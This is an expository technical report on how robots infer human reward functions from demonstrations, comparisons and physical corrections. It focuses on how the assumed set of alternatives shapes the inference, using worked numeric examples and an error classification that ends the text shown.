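# Modelling what a person could have done when learning rewards from their corrections

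## How a choice reveals a reward, and why the alternatives matter

In reward learning, an area of robotics and machine learning, a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. The older approach is for an engineer to write the objective by hand. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give a reason to learn it instead, which is that a badly written objective can encourage degenerate or dangerous behaviour. The machine observes a person performing a task, pushing or stopping the machine, or preferring one of its plans to another, and then looks for an objective that would make this behaviour sensible. This inference depends on an assumption about what else the person could have done. For example, someone who buys the only loaf left in a shop reveals very little about their taste in bread.

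*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of a person who steers an assistive robot arm by joystick and wants to teach it to carry a cup of coffee upright. The person cannot hold the cup level and spills some of the coffee on every attempt. The motion alone is not enough to determine whether the arm should learn to avoid spilling or to spill. A person who wanted to keep the coffee in the cup, but could do no better, might move the arm exactly as someone who wanted to pour most of it away would.

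This user's difficulty is a common result of controlling an assistive arm with a joystick. The arms often have six or seven degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), while conventional joysticks have one or two. According to *Development of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control System for Assistive Robotic Manipulators*, someone with a two-axis joystick therefore has to switch constantly between four control modes. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, participants did tasks that included taking a drink, using one mode to move the arm in the x–y plane and another to change the orientation of the wrist. With controls like these, nobody can straighten a cup while carrying it sideways.

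The arm itself can move without the interface's constraints. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, compared an arm that copied demonstrations from a constrained interface with an arm that used the same kind of demonstrations only to learn what counts as progress towards the goal. The copying arm took 100 seconds to complete a pick-and-place task and the other took 12, though some of that gap may come from the copying method rather than the interface.

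### Terms

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions of a robot or other agent during a task. For the coffee arm, it includes every position between cupboard and table and every command along the way. A *reward function* scores trajectories by how well they serve what the person wants. Researchers usually write it as a weighted sum of features, such as the tilt of the cup and its height above the table. The designer supplies the features, and the learner estimates the weights, θ.

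A *demonstration* is a trajectory that the person produces to show how the task should be done; a partial demonstration covers only some of the task. A *correction* is a change that the person makes to the machine's behaviour while it acts. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that carries a mug at an angle that will spill its contents, and a person who pushes the robot's arm. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its plan when the person lets go. The paper instead treats the push as evidence about θ, because people who intervene usually think the robot is doing the task wrongly.

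The rest of this report distinguishes two sets of options. The *feasible set*, $C_H$, contains the options the person could have chosen, given their body, interface, knowledge and attention. The *assumed set*, $C_R$, contains the options the learner believes the person was choosing from. The research papers call both choice sets. Freedman and colleagues point out that the assumed set is a belief about the person, distinct from the robot's own range of actions. The two are easy to confuse, and Jonnavittula and Losey find that much earlier work on learning from demonstrations confused them by assuming that people could have shown any trajectory consistent with the robot's dynamics.

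A learner's model of a person is *misspecified* when it differs from the real person. The learner *overestimates* the person if its assumed set contains the whole feasible set and more, and *underestimates* the person if its assumed set contains only part of the feasible set. The two sets can also overlap without either containing the other. Freedman and colleagues sort all these mismatches into classes and tentatively lean towards assuming a large set, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one.

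### Feedback as a choice

Both recommendations rest on the same model of how people give feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed it as a common way to describe methods that had developed separately. The paper claims that many kinds of behaviour amount to a choice from a set of options, and that the choice is approximately rational for the reward the person has in mind. To use a piece of behaviour as evidence about that reward, a designer has to specify the set of options and the *grounding*, a rule ψ that maps each option to a trajectory.

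The grounding is necessary because the reward function scores only trajectories, so neither a button press nor the sentence "Avoid the rug" has a reward of its own. A demonstration is already a trajectory, so grounding it is trivial. Grounding a push on a robot arm takes more work, because a shove at one moment has to be converted into a complete path.

With the set and the grounding in place, the probability that a person with reward weights θ picks option *c* from a set *C* is

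$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r_\theta(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r_\theta(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

The *Boltzmann-rational* model of choice gives each option a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. The probability that the person picks an option is its share of the total weight. If an option corresponds to several trajectories, the model uses their average reward. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours options with higher reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option in the set approaches 1.

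Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Of the many probability distributions that meet this condition, the Boltzmann distribution adds no further assumption because it has the highest entropy, meaning that it is the most evenly spread. Each value of ε corresponds to exactly one value of β, with a smaller shortfall giving a larger β.

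The shortfall ε is measured relative to the best option *in the set*, which matters later. A person who spills three quarters of the cup, and could not have spilled less, has no shortfall if the goal was an upright cup. If the assumed set also includes a perfectly level trajectory, the same person looks either very careless or uninterested in keeping the coffee in the cup. If β is fixed at a value that rules out that much carelessness, lack of interest is the only explanation left.

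Learning runs the model backwards. The learner starts with a prior belief P(θ) over possible weights, observes the choice, and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid c, C_R) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r_\theta(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C_R} \exp\big(\beta\, r_\theta(\psi(c'))\big)} \; P(\theta)$$

The person chose from $C_H$, but the learner does not have $C_H$, so the formula uses the learner's assumed set, $C_R$. The numerator contains only the option the person took, which the learner saw, and the prior does not depend on the choice, so the assumed set enters only through the denominator.

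The sum over $C_R$ depends on θ, so it does not cancel, as a constant factor would, when the learner rescales its beliefs to sum to one. If $C_R$ contains an option that would be excellent under some reward, then failing to choose it is strong evidence against that reward. An option that would be poor under a reward adds almost nothing to that reward's sum, so passing it over gives little evidence about that reward.

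A small navigation example from Jeon and colleagues shows, this time with features, that what a learner can infer from a choice depends on how the alternatives differ from it. A robot crosses a grid towards a goal, and a rug lies in the way. Shown one path over the rug and one around it, a person prefers the path around. The learner can now discard every reward that favours walking on rugs. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there, so the goal's value appears equally in every term of the fraction and cancels. If the person instead demonstrates a path to the goal, and the assumed set includes paths that never reach it, the learner can also discard rewards that make reaching the goal bad.

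### Comparison, demonstration, switching off

Jeon and colleagues tabulate the options and the grounding for ten kinds of feedback. Three of them cover the range of difficulty.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | Itself | Explicit |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | Itself | Implicit |
| Switching off | Press the button, or do nothing | Pressing: the robot's path so far, then standing still until time runs out. Doing nothing: the path the robot was going to follow | Implicit |

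In a comparison, the learner knows the set of options because it presented both of them to the person. Much of today's language-model training also uses this form of feedback. People choose between two responses, and developers fit a reward to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for a set of two.

Even so, people may not take in every option they are shown. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that an even split of votes can mean either that the responses are about equally good or that one has a serious flaw that is hard to spot. The usual fit treats both as a small difference in reward. When attention varies from pair to pair, the fitted reward can even put a pair in the wrong order although the majority favours the better item in every pair, as Xing shows with a three-item example. Human votes on language models from Chatbot Arena,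 a public site for such comparisons, also contained more circular preferences than sampling noise would explain. The theory predicts this, but circular preferences could have other causes.

A demonstration comes without a list of alternatives, so the learner assumes that the person searched, at least roughly, through all possible trajectories and produced a good one. If that assumption holds, a single demonstration conveys a lot about the reward. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, which builds on the 2020 framework, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a learner five pieces of feedback of a single type and measured how large a region of reward weights remained consistent with them. Demonstrations left the smallest region, because each one ranks the demonstrated behaviour above many alternatives at once, whereas a single comparison supplies one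 constraint. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region. Jeon and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in grid experiments, where demonstrations taught most at the start and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later.

There is an incentive to assume a large set of alternatives, because each demonstration then provides more information about the reward. But the extra information comes from assuming that the person rejected all the other trajectories, and people can't reject trajectories they could never have produced.

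A person with an off switch has only two options, to press it or not, but the choice set is still implicit because no one states those options to the person. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot with an off switch as a one-step game. Jeon and colleagues extended the choice to whole trajectories. When the person presses the switch, the learner infers that standing still from then on is better than what the robot was about to do.

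Under the same model, *not* pressing the button can also be evidence. A person who stands beside the button, watches the arm and lets it continue has provided some evidence that the plan is acceptable. But the feasible set of someone who has left the room contains only doing nothing. That choice has probability 1 under every reward, so Bayes' rule leaves the learner's belief unchanged. A learner that wrongly assumes this person could have pressed the button will treat their absence as approval. The two-option set can also be too small. Jeon and colleagues observe that someone who pressed the button when they could have pushed the arm or spoken to it has made a further choice that the two options omit.

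Jeon and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. Implicit sets are useful because a person can choose from a range of options that no one could list or display. But Jeon and colleagues warned that the learner does not observe the set, so it may get the set wrong and then infer a worse reward. They did not analyse the problem further, and both of the analyses that disagree about which way to err cite their paper as a starting point.

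### The coffee cup in numbers

In Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee example, the person can do no better than spill 75% of the cup, and the robot initially considers two rewards equally likely, one for keeping the cup upright and one for spilling. They describe the example in words, but a few invented numbers show how the inference goes wrong.

Let each option be the share of coffee spilled: *s* = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Under the reward "upright" a trajectory scores −*s*, and under "spill" it scores +*s*. Each reward has prior probability one half, and β = 5. The person can manage only 0.75 or 1, and chooses 0.75. The Boltzmann weights are:

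| Share spilled, *s* | Weight under "upright", exp(−5*s*) | Weight under "spill", exp(5*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00000 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.28650 | 3.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.08208 | 12.18 |
| 0.75 (chosen) | 0.02352 | 42.52 |
| 1 | 0.00674 | 148.41 |
| Sum over 0.75 and 1 | 0.03026 | 190.93 |
| Sum over all five | 1.39885 | 207.61 |

Take first a learner whose assumed set equals the feasible set, so that only 0.75 and 1 count. A person who wanted the cup upright would choose 0.75 with probability 0.02352 / 0.03026 = 0.777. A person who wanted to spill would choose it with probability 42.52 / 190.93 = 0.223. The equal priors cancel, and the belief in "upright" becomes

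0.777 / (0.777 + 0.223) = 77.7%.

Now let the learner assume that all five options were open. The probability of choosing 0.75 becomes 0.02352 / 1.39885 = 0.0168 under "upright" and 42.52 / 207.61 = 0.2048 under "spill". The belief in "upright" becomes

0.0168 / (0.0168 + 0.2048) = 7.6%.

The person did the same thing both times, so the numerators, 0.02352 and 42.52, are the same in both calculations and only the denominators changed. Adding three options that the person could never have reached cut the probability of the choice by a factor of about 46 under "upright", because a person who wanted a level cup would almost always have taken one of them. Under "spill" the probability fell by less than a tenth, because a person who wanted to spill would rarely have chosen them. In this example, which reward the choice supports depends on which side of the middle of the set it lies. Spilling 0.75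 is at the careful end of a range from 0.75 to 1, but towards the careless end of a range from 0 to 1.

The learner with the wrong set is also more confident. *Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is, so lower entropy means higher confidence. Two equally likely rewards have an entropy of 1 bit. After the demonstration, the entropy is 0.77 bits with the true set and 0.39 bits with the wrong set, which includes all five options.

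Suppose the arm can carry out any of the five options itself and maximises its expected reward. With the true set, its average reward for spilling a share *s* is about −0.55*s*, so it spills nothing and does better than its teacher could. If it assumes all five options were available, the average is about +0.85*s*, and it empties the cup. If the learner had more candidate rewards to choose from, including one that favours exactly this much tilt, it might copy the demonstration, which is the failure Jonnavittula and Losey describe for standard methods. *Regret* is the true reward lost by acting on a learned reward. The regret of emptying the cup is 1 if the baseline is a perfect delivery and 0.25 if the baseline is the person's own attempt, so a regret figure should be reported with its baseline.

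Neither changing β nor adding data corrects a learner that wrongly assumes all five options were available. Jonnavittula and Losey state that with a full range of alternatives the robot comes to favour "spill" for any β above zero, and the same holds in this example. The odds of "upright" against "spill" are exp(−0.5β) with five options and exp(0.25β) with the true two, so a larger β makes the mistaken learner more certain, and a smaller one only brings it closer to even odds. Further demonstrations multiply the odds again. If the person repeats the same attempt, the belief in "upright" rises from 77.7% to 92.4% with the true set but falls from 7.6% to 0.7% with all five options assumed.

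## What a correction is compared with

To learn from a push on a robot arm, a method needs a grounding for the push and a set of alternatives to compare it with. Researchers have tried sets ranging from every imaginable force to only the robot's own plan, and the choice of set changes what the method learns from the same push.

### Pushes as observations of a hidden objective

Losey and colleagues, building on conference papers by Bajcsy and colleagues from 2017 and 2018, treat the weights θ as a part of the world the robot cannot observe directly. The robot can measure the positions and speeds of its joints, *x*. It applies torques $u_R$ to them, the person adds torques $u_H$ by pushing, and the arm responds to the sum. A push is then an observation of θ, much as a sensor reading is an observation of a position. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard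 model for acting with incomplete information.

The reward at each moment is

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi(x, u_R, u_H) - \lambda \lVert u_H \rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual weighted sum of features. The second is an effort penalty proportional to the square of the person's force, so doubling the force quadruples the penalty. It reflects the idea that people would rather have the arm do the job without their help.

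The choice formula from the previous section then gives the probability of a push:

$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R, \theta) = \frac{\exp Q(x, u_R + u_H; \theta)}{\int \exp Q(x, u_R + \tilde u_H; \theta)\, d\tilde u_H}$$

*Q* is the total reward that would follow from this push if the robot behaved perfectly afterwards. The integral in the denominator runs over every possible $\tilde u_H$, so the assumed set contains every combination of joint torques. The effort penalty makes hard pushes unlikely, but it is the same in every direction and doesn't rule any push out. Someone holding a seven-jointed arm with one hand, from one side of a table, can produce far fewer of these combinations.

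No robot can work out that integral while a person is holding its arm, so Losey and colleagues simplify. The robot keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a full belief, and it converts the push into a whole trajectory that the person presumably intended:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the robot's plan, and $U_H$ contains the person's force at the moment of the push and zeros at all other times. The number μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix *A* ties each point on the path to its neighbours, so that the path bends smoothly and its two ends stay in place. Without it, only the corrected point would move. Jeon and colleagues use the same grounding in their general framework and write it as $\xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q$, where $\Delta q$ is a change in the arm's configuration. Their set of options for a correction consists of all such changes, so they too assume that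 the person could have moved the arm from any posture to any other.

### The robot's own plan as the only alternative

The learner would still have to add up the rewards of all possible intended trajectories. Losey and colleagues avoid this with Laplace's method, a standard way of approximating an integral from the behaviour of the function near one point. They use the robot's own plan as that point, and the probability becomes

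$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \approx \exp\big(R(\xi_H;\theta) - R(\xi_R;\theta) - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2\big)$$

where *R* is the reward of a whole trajectory. Every alternative except the robot's plan has gone from the formula. The effort term does not depend on θ, so it has no influence on which weights the learner prefers. The learner now looks for weights that make the intended trajectory much better than the plan, while a prior keeps the weights near their starting values. The solution is a one-line update:

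$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

Φ adds up each feature along a trajectory, and α sets the size of each weight update. If the pushed path carries a cup closer to the table than the planned path did, the robot increases its weight on closeness to the table in proportion to the difference, then replans the rest of the task with the new weights.

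Ten people tried this on a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup at a bad angle, too high above a table, or over a laptop. They used less force and time to correct the learning arm than an arm that gave way and then returned to its plan. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of their wishes at 5.1 and the other arm's at 1.7, although they did not find the learning arm any more predictable. Each task had only one unknown weight, so a push could not teach the arm a wrong trade-off between two features. With two unknown weights, what the arm learns depends heavily on which pushes its model assumes the person could have made.

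### A push along the diagonal

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup past a laptop, and the two features are the cup's height and its distance from the laptop. The person wants the cup higher and does not care about the laptop, so the true weights are θ = (1, 0). The arm's joints are positioned so that a person can push it only along one diagonal, so lifting the cup also moves it away from the laptop by the same amount. When the person lifts the cup with a push of length 1, each feature increases by 0.71.

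Now let the learner assume that the person could have made a push of length 1 in any direction. The gains from a few of those pushes are:

| Push (height, distance) | Gain if only height matters, θ = (1, 0) | Gain if both matter equally, θ = (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight up (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Up the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), chosen | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Straight away from the laptop (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.71 |
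| Down the diagonal (−0.71, −0.71) | −0.71 | −1.00 |

A person who cared only about height would have pushed straight up. The diagonal push is the best push of length 1 only if the weights point in the same direction, so the learner infers equal weights, (1, 1) up to scale, and concludes that the person wants to protect the laptop.

A learner that accounts for the joints compares the push up the diagonal only with a push down it. Going up is at least as good whenever θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 0. Half of all possible weights satisfy this condition, including the true ones. So do the weights (1, −0.5), which would describe someone who wants the cup nearer to the laptop but cares more about its height.

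The effort penalty shows more exactly where the two learners part. Let *s* be the length of the push along the diagonal. Write $T = (\theta_1 + \theta_2)/\sqrt2$ for the part of the weights that lies along the diagonal and $D = (\theta_1 - \theta_2)/\sqrt2$ for the part that lies across it. With β = 1, and apart from constants, the log-probability of the push is

$$\text{any push possible:}\quad sT - \lambda s^2 - \frac{T^2 + D^2}{4\lambda}$$

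$$\text{diagonal only:}\quad sT - \lambda s^2 - \frac{T^2}{4\lambda}$$

In both lines, the first two terms are the gain from the chosen push minus the effort, and the last term is the best net gain that the assumed set offers. The only difference is $D^2/4\lambda$. A learner that assumes the person can push freely finds the observed push less probable the further *D* is from zero, so it treats the lack of movement across the diagonal as evidence that the person wanted none. A learner that knows the limit infers nothing from this lack of movement, because the person could not have moved the arm that way. Both learners use the length of the push, and if the person chose the best length, both correctly infer that θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The first learner then settles on (0.5, 0.5), while the second still treats every pair of weights that adds up to 1 as possible.

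The approximation of Losey and colleagues omits the last term. Starting from (0, 0), their update moves the estimate by α(0.71, 0.71), which again means equal weights. The two-way comparison behind the update is sound. Pushing up the diagonal beats leaving the plan alone for every θ with θ₁ + θ₂ > 0, which is the same half of the weights that the better-informed learner keeps. The weights come out equal because the method picks one point from that half, and a prior that favours neither feature puts the point in the middle. This is a reasonable first guess, but a single estimate does not show how many other weights would explain the push equally well.

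The guess can still lead the robot to choose a worse plan. Suppose one plan raises the cup by 1 unit and leaves its distance from the laptop unchanged, and another raises it by 0.4 and moves it 0.8 further away. With weights (1, 1), the plans score 1.0 and 1.2, so the robot picks the second. The person would score them 1.0 and 0.4, so the regret relative to the first plan is 0.6. A learner that accounted for the joints would make the same mistake if it had to choose right after the first push, since the average of its half-plane also lies on the diagonal.

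Accounting for the limit also helps when there are more corrections. Suppose that later in the task the arm yields only along the opposite diagonal, where lifting the cup brings it *closer* to the laptop, and the person lifts it anyway. The better-informed learner adds the condition θ₁ ≥ θ₂, and the weights that satisfy both conditions form a wedge centred on the true weights, (1, 0). Repeating either push does not change the wedge, but it does change the additive update's estimate. If we ignore any replanning between pushes, three pushes along the first diagonal and one along the second give an estimate proportional to (2, 1). That ratio reflects how much time the arm spent in each position and is unrelated to the laptop.

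### One feature at a time

Losey and colleagues had noticed that people change some features by accident. Someone who pulls a robot arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup it is holding, and the update above then changes the weight for tilt as well. Their remedy assumes that a person means to change only one feature with each push. The full method works out how the features would shift if the person wanted to alter one particular weight, repeats this for each weight, and picks the one that best matches the observed shift. For speed, they instead update only the weight of the feature that changed most. The features need a common scale for their changes to be compared in this way.

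The first test of the one-feature rule used a simulated person who wanted a cup carried closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot in 5.24 time steps on average when it updated all the weights, compared with 3.56 when it used the one-feature rule. With a simulated person who made no errors, the robot behaved identically under both methods.

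Twelve people then used both versions on a real arm, in two tasks. In one task the arm carried a cup too high above the table and did everything else correctly. In the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers showed the participants the desired path and told them which version they were using, but not how to teach it.

When two weights were wrong, the one-feature rule produced weights closer in direction to the true ones than the full update did, and both the height and the angle came out nearer to their targets. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the angle, which was already right, but the final height was significantly further from its target than with the full update. One possible reason is that some downward pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the rule did not update the height weight. In both tasks the rule produced fewer updates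 in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what they had taught. They did not push for less time or with less force, or rate themselves as more successful. Eleven of the twelve participants had technical backgrounds, so people who know less about how robots learn might get different results.

The rule works when the accidental change is smaller than the one the person intended, but a limit of the person's body or the robot's arm can easily cause a larger side effect. When a push moves the arm along the exact diagonal, height and distance from the laptop change equally. If the joints lay slightly differently, so that each push raised the height by 0.6 and the distance from the laptop by 0.8, the rule would update only the laptop weight, and the robot would never learn about height however many times the person pushed.

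### Comparing the push with its neighbours

A correction can be compared with the robot's plan, which is only one alternative, or with all possible pushes, which are too many to compute. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses alternatives close to what the person did. It also needs no hand-written features, because a neural network learns to score the robot's states directly. In the paper's example, a factory worker teaches a robot arm to attach a chair leg, and the arm may not have been programmed with a feature such as the angle of the leg.

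Without features, the learner cannot compute a feature difference, so it needs examples of worse behaviour. The method creates them by slightly deforming the person's demonstration or correction, then trains the network to score the original above the deformed copies. The person can also rank several of the robot's attempts, and the robot can choose the attempts whose ranking would most reduce its uncertainty. A single network can learn from all of this feedback because each kind compares better behaviour with worse.

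Here the learner assumes that the person could have done something *slightly* different, which is a weaker assumption than that they could have done anything. It doesn't require the joystick user from the coffee example to have been capable of keeping the cup perfectly level. But it still fails for that user, who was already at the limit of what they could do. They would have preferred a slightly different trajectory that spilled 70% of the coffee instead of 75%, but they could not produce it. If the deformed copies include that trajectory, the network learns to score it below the one that spilled more.

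The same thing happens when the person pushes diagonally. The near neighbours of that push include one tilted slightly towards straight up and one tilted slightly towards the side. Among pushes of equal length, only equal weights rank the diagonal above both, so comparing it with its neighbours gives the same wrong answer as comparing it with every possible push. A smaller assumed set does not help if it still includes pushes in directions the person could not move.

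Mehta and Losey report that their method learned manipulation tasks more accurately than earlier methods, in simulation and with real users, particularly when the task was new or unexpected. That advantage is probably due largely to dropping the fixed features, so it provides little evidence on whether nearby alternatives are the right ones to compare with a correction from a person with limited control.

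### Extending a correction to the whole task

A correction usually covers a few seconds of a longer task, so the learner has to infer what the person would have wanted for the rest. The smooth deformation fills in the rest with a fixed rule that brings the path back to its original end point. Zhang and Dragan's *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* instead treats a local correction as a partial demonstration and extrapolates from it to the full trajectory that the person had in mind, according to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026).

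The choice of extension affects what the learner infers. Suppose a person lifts a cup halfway along its path. The fixed rule lets the cup sink again towards the end, while an extrapolation might keep it high until it arrives. The extrapolated path has a greater total height, so the same push would change the height weight more.

Calling the result a demonstration also means comparing it with all possible trajectories, since those are the alternatives to a demonstration in Jeon and colleagues' framework. The learner would then treat the person as having rejected other ways of doing parts of the task that they did not correct. The person may have been content with those parts, or may have let go of the arm because it had moved out of reach.

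### Using only the direction

In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) object to constructing an intended trajectory at all, because doing so may distort what the person meant. They also think earlier methods read too much into the size of a correction. If the corrected path has to be better than the plan, people must judge carefully how far to push, and the margin for error shrinks as the robot improves. For example, if a cup is 2 cm too high and errors in either direction are equally bad, the person can lower it by any amount less than 4 cm and still improve its position. Once the cup is only 1 cm too high, lowering it by 3 cm makes things worse, and a learner that assumes the corrected path is better would draw the wrong conclusion even though the person pushed in the right direction.

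Their method therefore uses the direction and ignores the size. It works with a cost *J*, which the robot tries to minimise, and assumes of each correction $a_k$ that

$$\langle -\nabla J(\theta^*),\; a_k \rangle > 0$$

where θ* stands for the true weights. The gradient term is the change to the robot's commands that would lower the true cost fastest, starting from the current trajectory. The condition requires the person's push to lie within 90 degrees of it. Half of all possible pushes satisfy this, however close the robot is to the desired motion.

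Because the cost is a weighted sum of features, each correction becomes a linear inequality on the weights, $\langle h_k, \theta^* \rangle + b_k < 0$. The robot can compute $h_k$ and $b_k$ from its own trajectory and the push. It starts with a box of possible weights and picks a guess from it. Each correction defines a boundary through the box, and the robot discards the weights on the wrong side before it picks a new guess and replans. The boundary always passes through the current guess, because the current trajectory is optimal under that guess and no small push could improve it. The two pieces can differ in size, depending on where the guess was and which way the person pushed.

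This works well for the diagonal push. With a starting guess of (0, 0), the boundary is the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, and the learner discards the weights below it. It reaches the same result as a learner that models the joints, without modelling them or the person. It only assumes that the push improved on doing nothing, which is true for anyone who pushes sensibly within their limits.

This caution means that the learner gets much less information from each push, which rules out half of the weights instead of pointing to a single set. The cuts are also permanent, so if a push goes the wrong way, the learner discards the true weights and no later correction can bring them back. Jin and colleagues relax the requirement by averaging several pushes before each cut, so that it has to hold only on average. Averaging handles slips that cancel out, but it helps less when someone's interface distorts every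 push in the same way, by enough to turn an improvement into a deterioration. In a user study with two games and an experiment with a real quadrotor, the method succeeded more often than earlier ones and needed fewer corrections.

### Corrections that only make sense together

People sometimes have to make one thing worse before they can improve the overall result. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the dry side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. A learner that treats each push as a separate choice infers from the first push that the person does not mind the bag being deformed.

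Their method scores the whole sequence. For *K* corrections that produce the trajectories $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^K$, the score is

$$S(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \delta^{K-t} R(\xi^t; \theta) - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{K} \lVert a^t \rVert^2$$

The first sum rewards good behaviour at every stage, with δ controlling how much the earlier stages count. The second is the effort penalty again, and it makes any reward unlikely under which some of the pushes would have been pointless. The learner then compares the score with the best that anyone could have achieved:

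$$P(\text{sequence} \mid \theta) \approx \frac{\exp S(\theta)}{\exp \max S(\theta)}$$

The maximum runs over all sequences of *K* corrections, each with its own timing and forces. Finding this maximum is slow, so the researchers compute it in advance for a sample of possible weights, by trying random timings and optimising the forces for each. During the task, the robot only has to score what the person did.

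In the grocery bag example, a small squeeze therefore does not count against a reward that values the bag's shape, as long as the best possible sequence would also have squeezed it a little. The method corrects for the order in which people have to do things only if the search is restricted in the same way. If the search could move both arms at once, it would find a sequence that never squeezed the bag, and the person would look careless again.

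In a test with nine people and two real arms, the robot had to pick the right reward out of three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the sequence, 53% when it considered only the final trajectory, and 31% when it treated each push independently, which is about the same as guessing. Results varied widely between participants, and each contributed only five trials. In a separate web simulation with 15 people and a single robot, the final trajectory worked about as well as the sequence. The person could fix nearly everything in that simulation, so the final trajectory showed what they wanted. The final trajectory in the bag task could not show this, because in parts of it the bag was still squeezed in ways the person had been unable to prevent.

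### Stepping in, or not yet

People also decide *when* to correct a robot. At each moment they can step in or wait, so someone who corrects it after eight seconds first waited for eight seconds. As with the off switch, waiting is evidence of approval only if the person was watching and could have reached the arm.

Wang and colleagues studied this with data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. The participants believed that the arm was learning from them, but it was following fixed paths, some of them deliberately wrong. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would step in, using features of the arm's motion such as how directly it was heading for the goal, rather than assuming that people choose the best moment. The model therefore includes slow reactions and late decisions to the extent that they appear in the data. It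 predicted interventions better than a baseline that used only the Boltzmann-style measure of how inefficient the path had become, which suggests that people react to more than lost reward.

To infer which location the person was aiming for, the model calculates how likely a correction at that moment would have been under each possible goal. The researchers combined this with where the person grasped the arm and the direction in which they first moved it. For corrections in the first 90% of the path, the combination located the goal more accurately than either source alone, so a robot could estimate where the person was leading it before they had finished.

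Timing did not help in two situations. When the researchers included corrections from the very end of the path, combining timing with location did worse than using location alone. People who step in that late usually grasp the arm close to the goal, so the arm's position already largely indicates where the goal is. The fixed weighting, which heavily favoured timing, may have contributed. Timing also did not help when the model's input included the point where the person let go of the arm, because people usually let go very near the goal. Timing might still be useful in tasks where the end point reveals less, but the study did not test any.

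In a follow-up on 876 corrections from the same participants, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) turned both the timing and the content of each correction into pairwise comparisons. After the intervention, each point on the corrected path counts as better than the corresponding point on the robot's planned path. Before the intervention, each moment counts as better than the next, assuming the motion gets steadily worse until the person intervenes. A version that assumed the motion first improves and then declines was less accurate.

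Comparisons from after the intervention identified the goal well, and those from before it accurately predicted when a person would step in. Combining the two worked well on both tasks, but was not significantly better than the best single source on either. The method inferred the goal much more accurately when it compared the paths point by point. Its average error, measured as divergence from the correct distribution, was then 0.07, compared with 0.70 when it made a single comparison between the two paths' average values.

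The follow-up also included a baseline adapted from MILE, an earlier method by Korkmaz and Bıyık, which treats every moment before the correction as a decision not to intervene. During the correction, it compares each step the person took with random steps of the same length in other directions, much like the learner that assumed free pushes of length 1. This baseline was significantly worse than the combined method at identifying the goal, and it was less accurate on people whose corrections it had not seen in training. It also differs from the combined method in several other ways, so the result does not show that the random steps caused the worse performance. Neither study let a robot act on what it had learned, so neither shows whether better inferences from timing would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

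## Five ways the assumed set can be wrong

Freedman and colleagues introduce their analysis of wrong assumed sets with the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The supermarket stocks an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a dull-looking pack that costs less and contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A learner that assumes the shopper considered both packs will wrongly infer that they like flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts, because the packs differ in all three respects.

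The shopper could easily have reached the dull pack. It was outside the feasible set only because they never noticed it. That left them with one option, so a learner that accounted for this would learn nothing from the purchase.

### The classification

Freedman and colleagues classify wrong assumed sets with a letter and a number. The letter shows which sets contain the best option, meaning the one with the highest true reward in the person's actual set and the assumed set combined. In class A, both sets contain it. In class B, only the assumed set does, so the learner wrongly assumes that the person can choose it. The number shows how the two sets overlap.

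| | 1: assumed set is only part of the feasible set | 2: assumed set contains the feasible set and more | 3: each set contains something the other lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: the person can choose the best option** | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| **B: the learner only assumes they can** | Impossible | B2 | B3 |

B1 cannot occur when every option in the assumed set is feasible, because the person then has the best option in that set.

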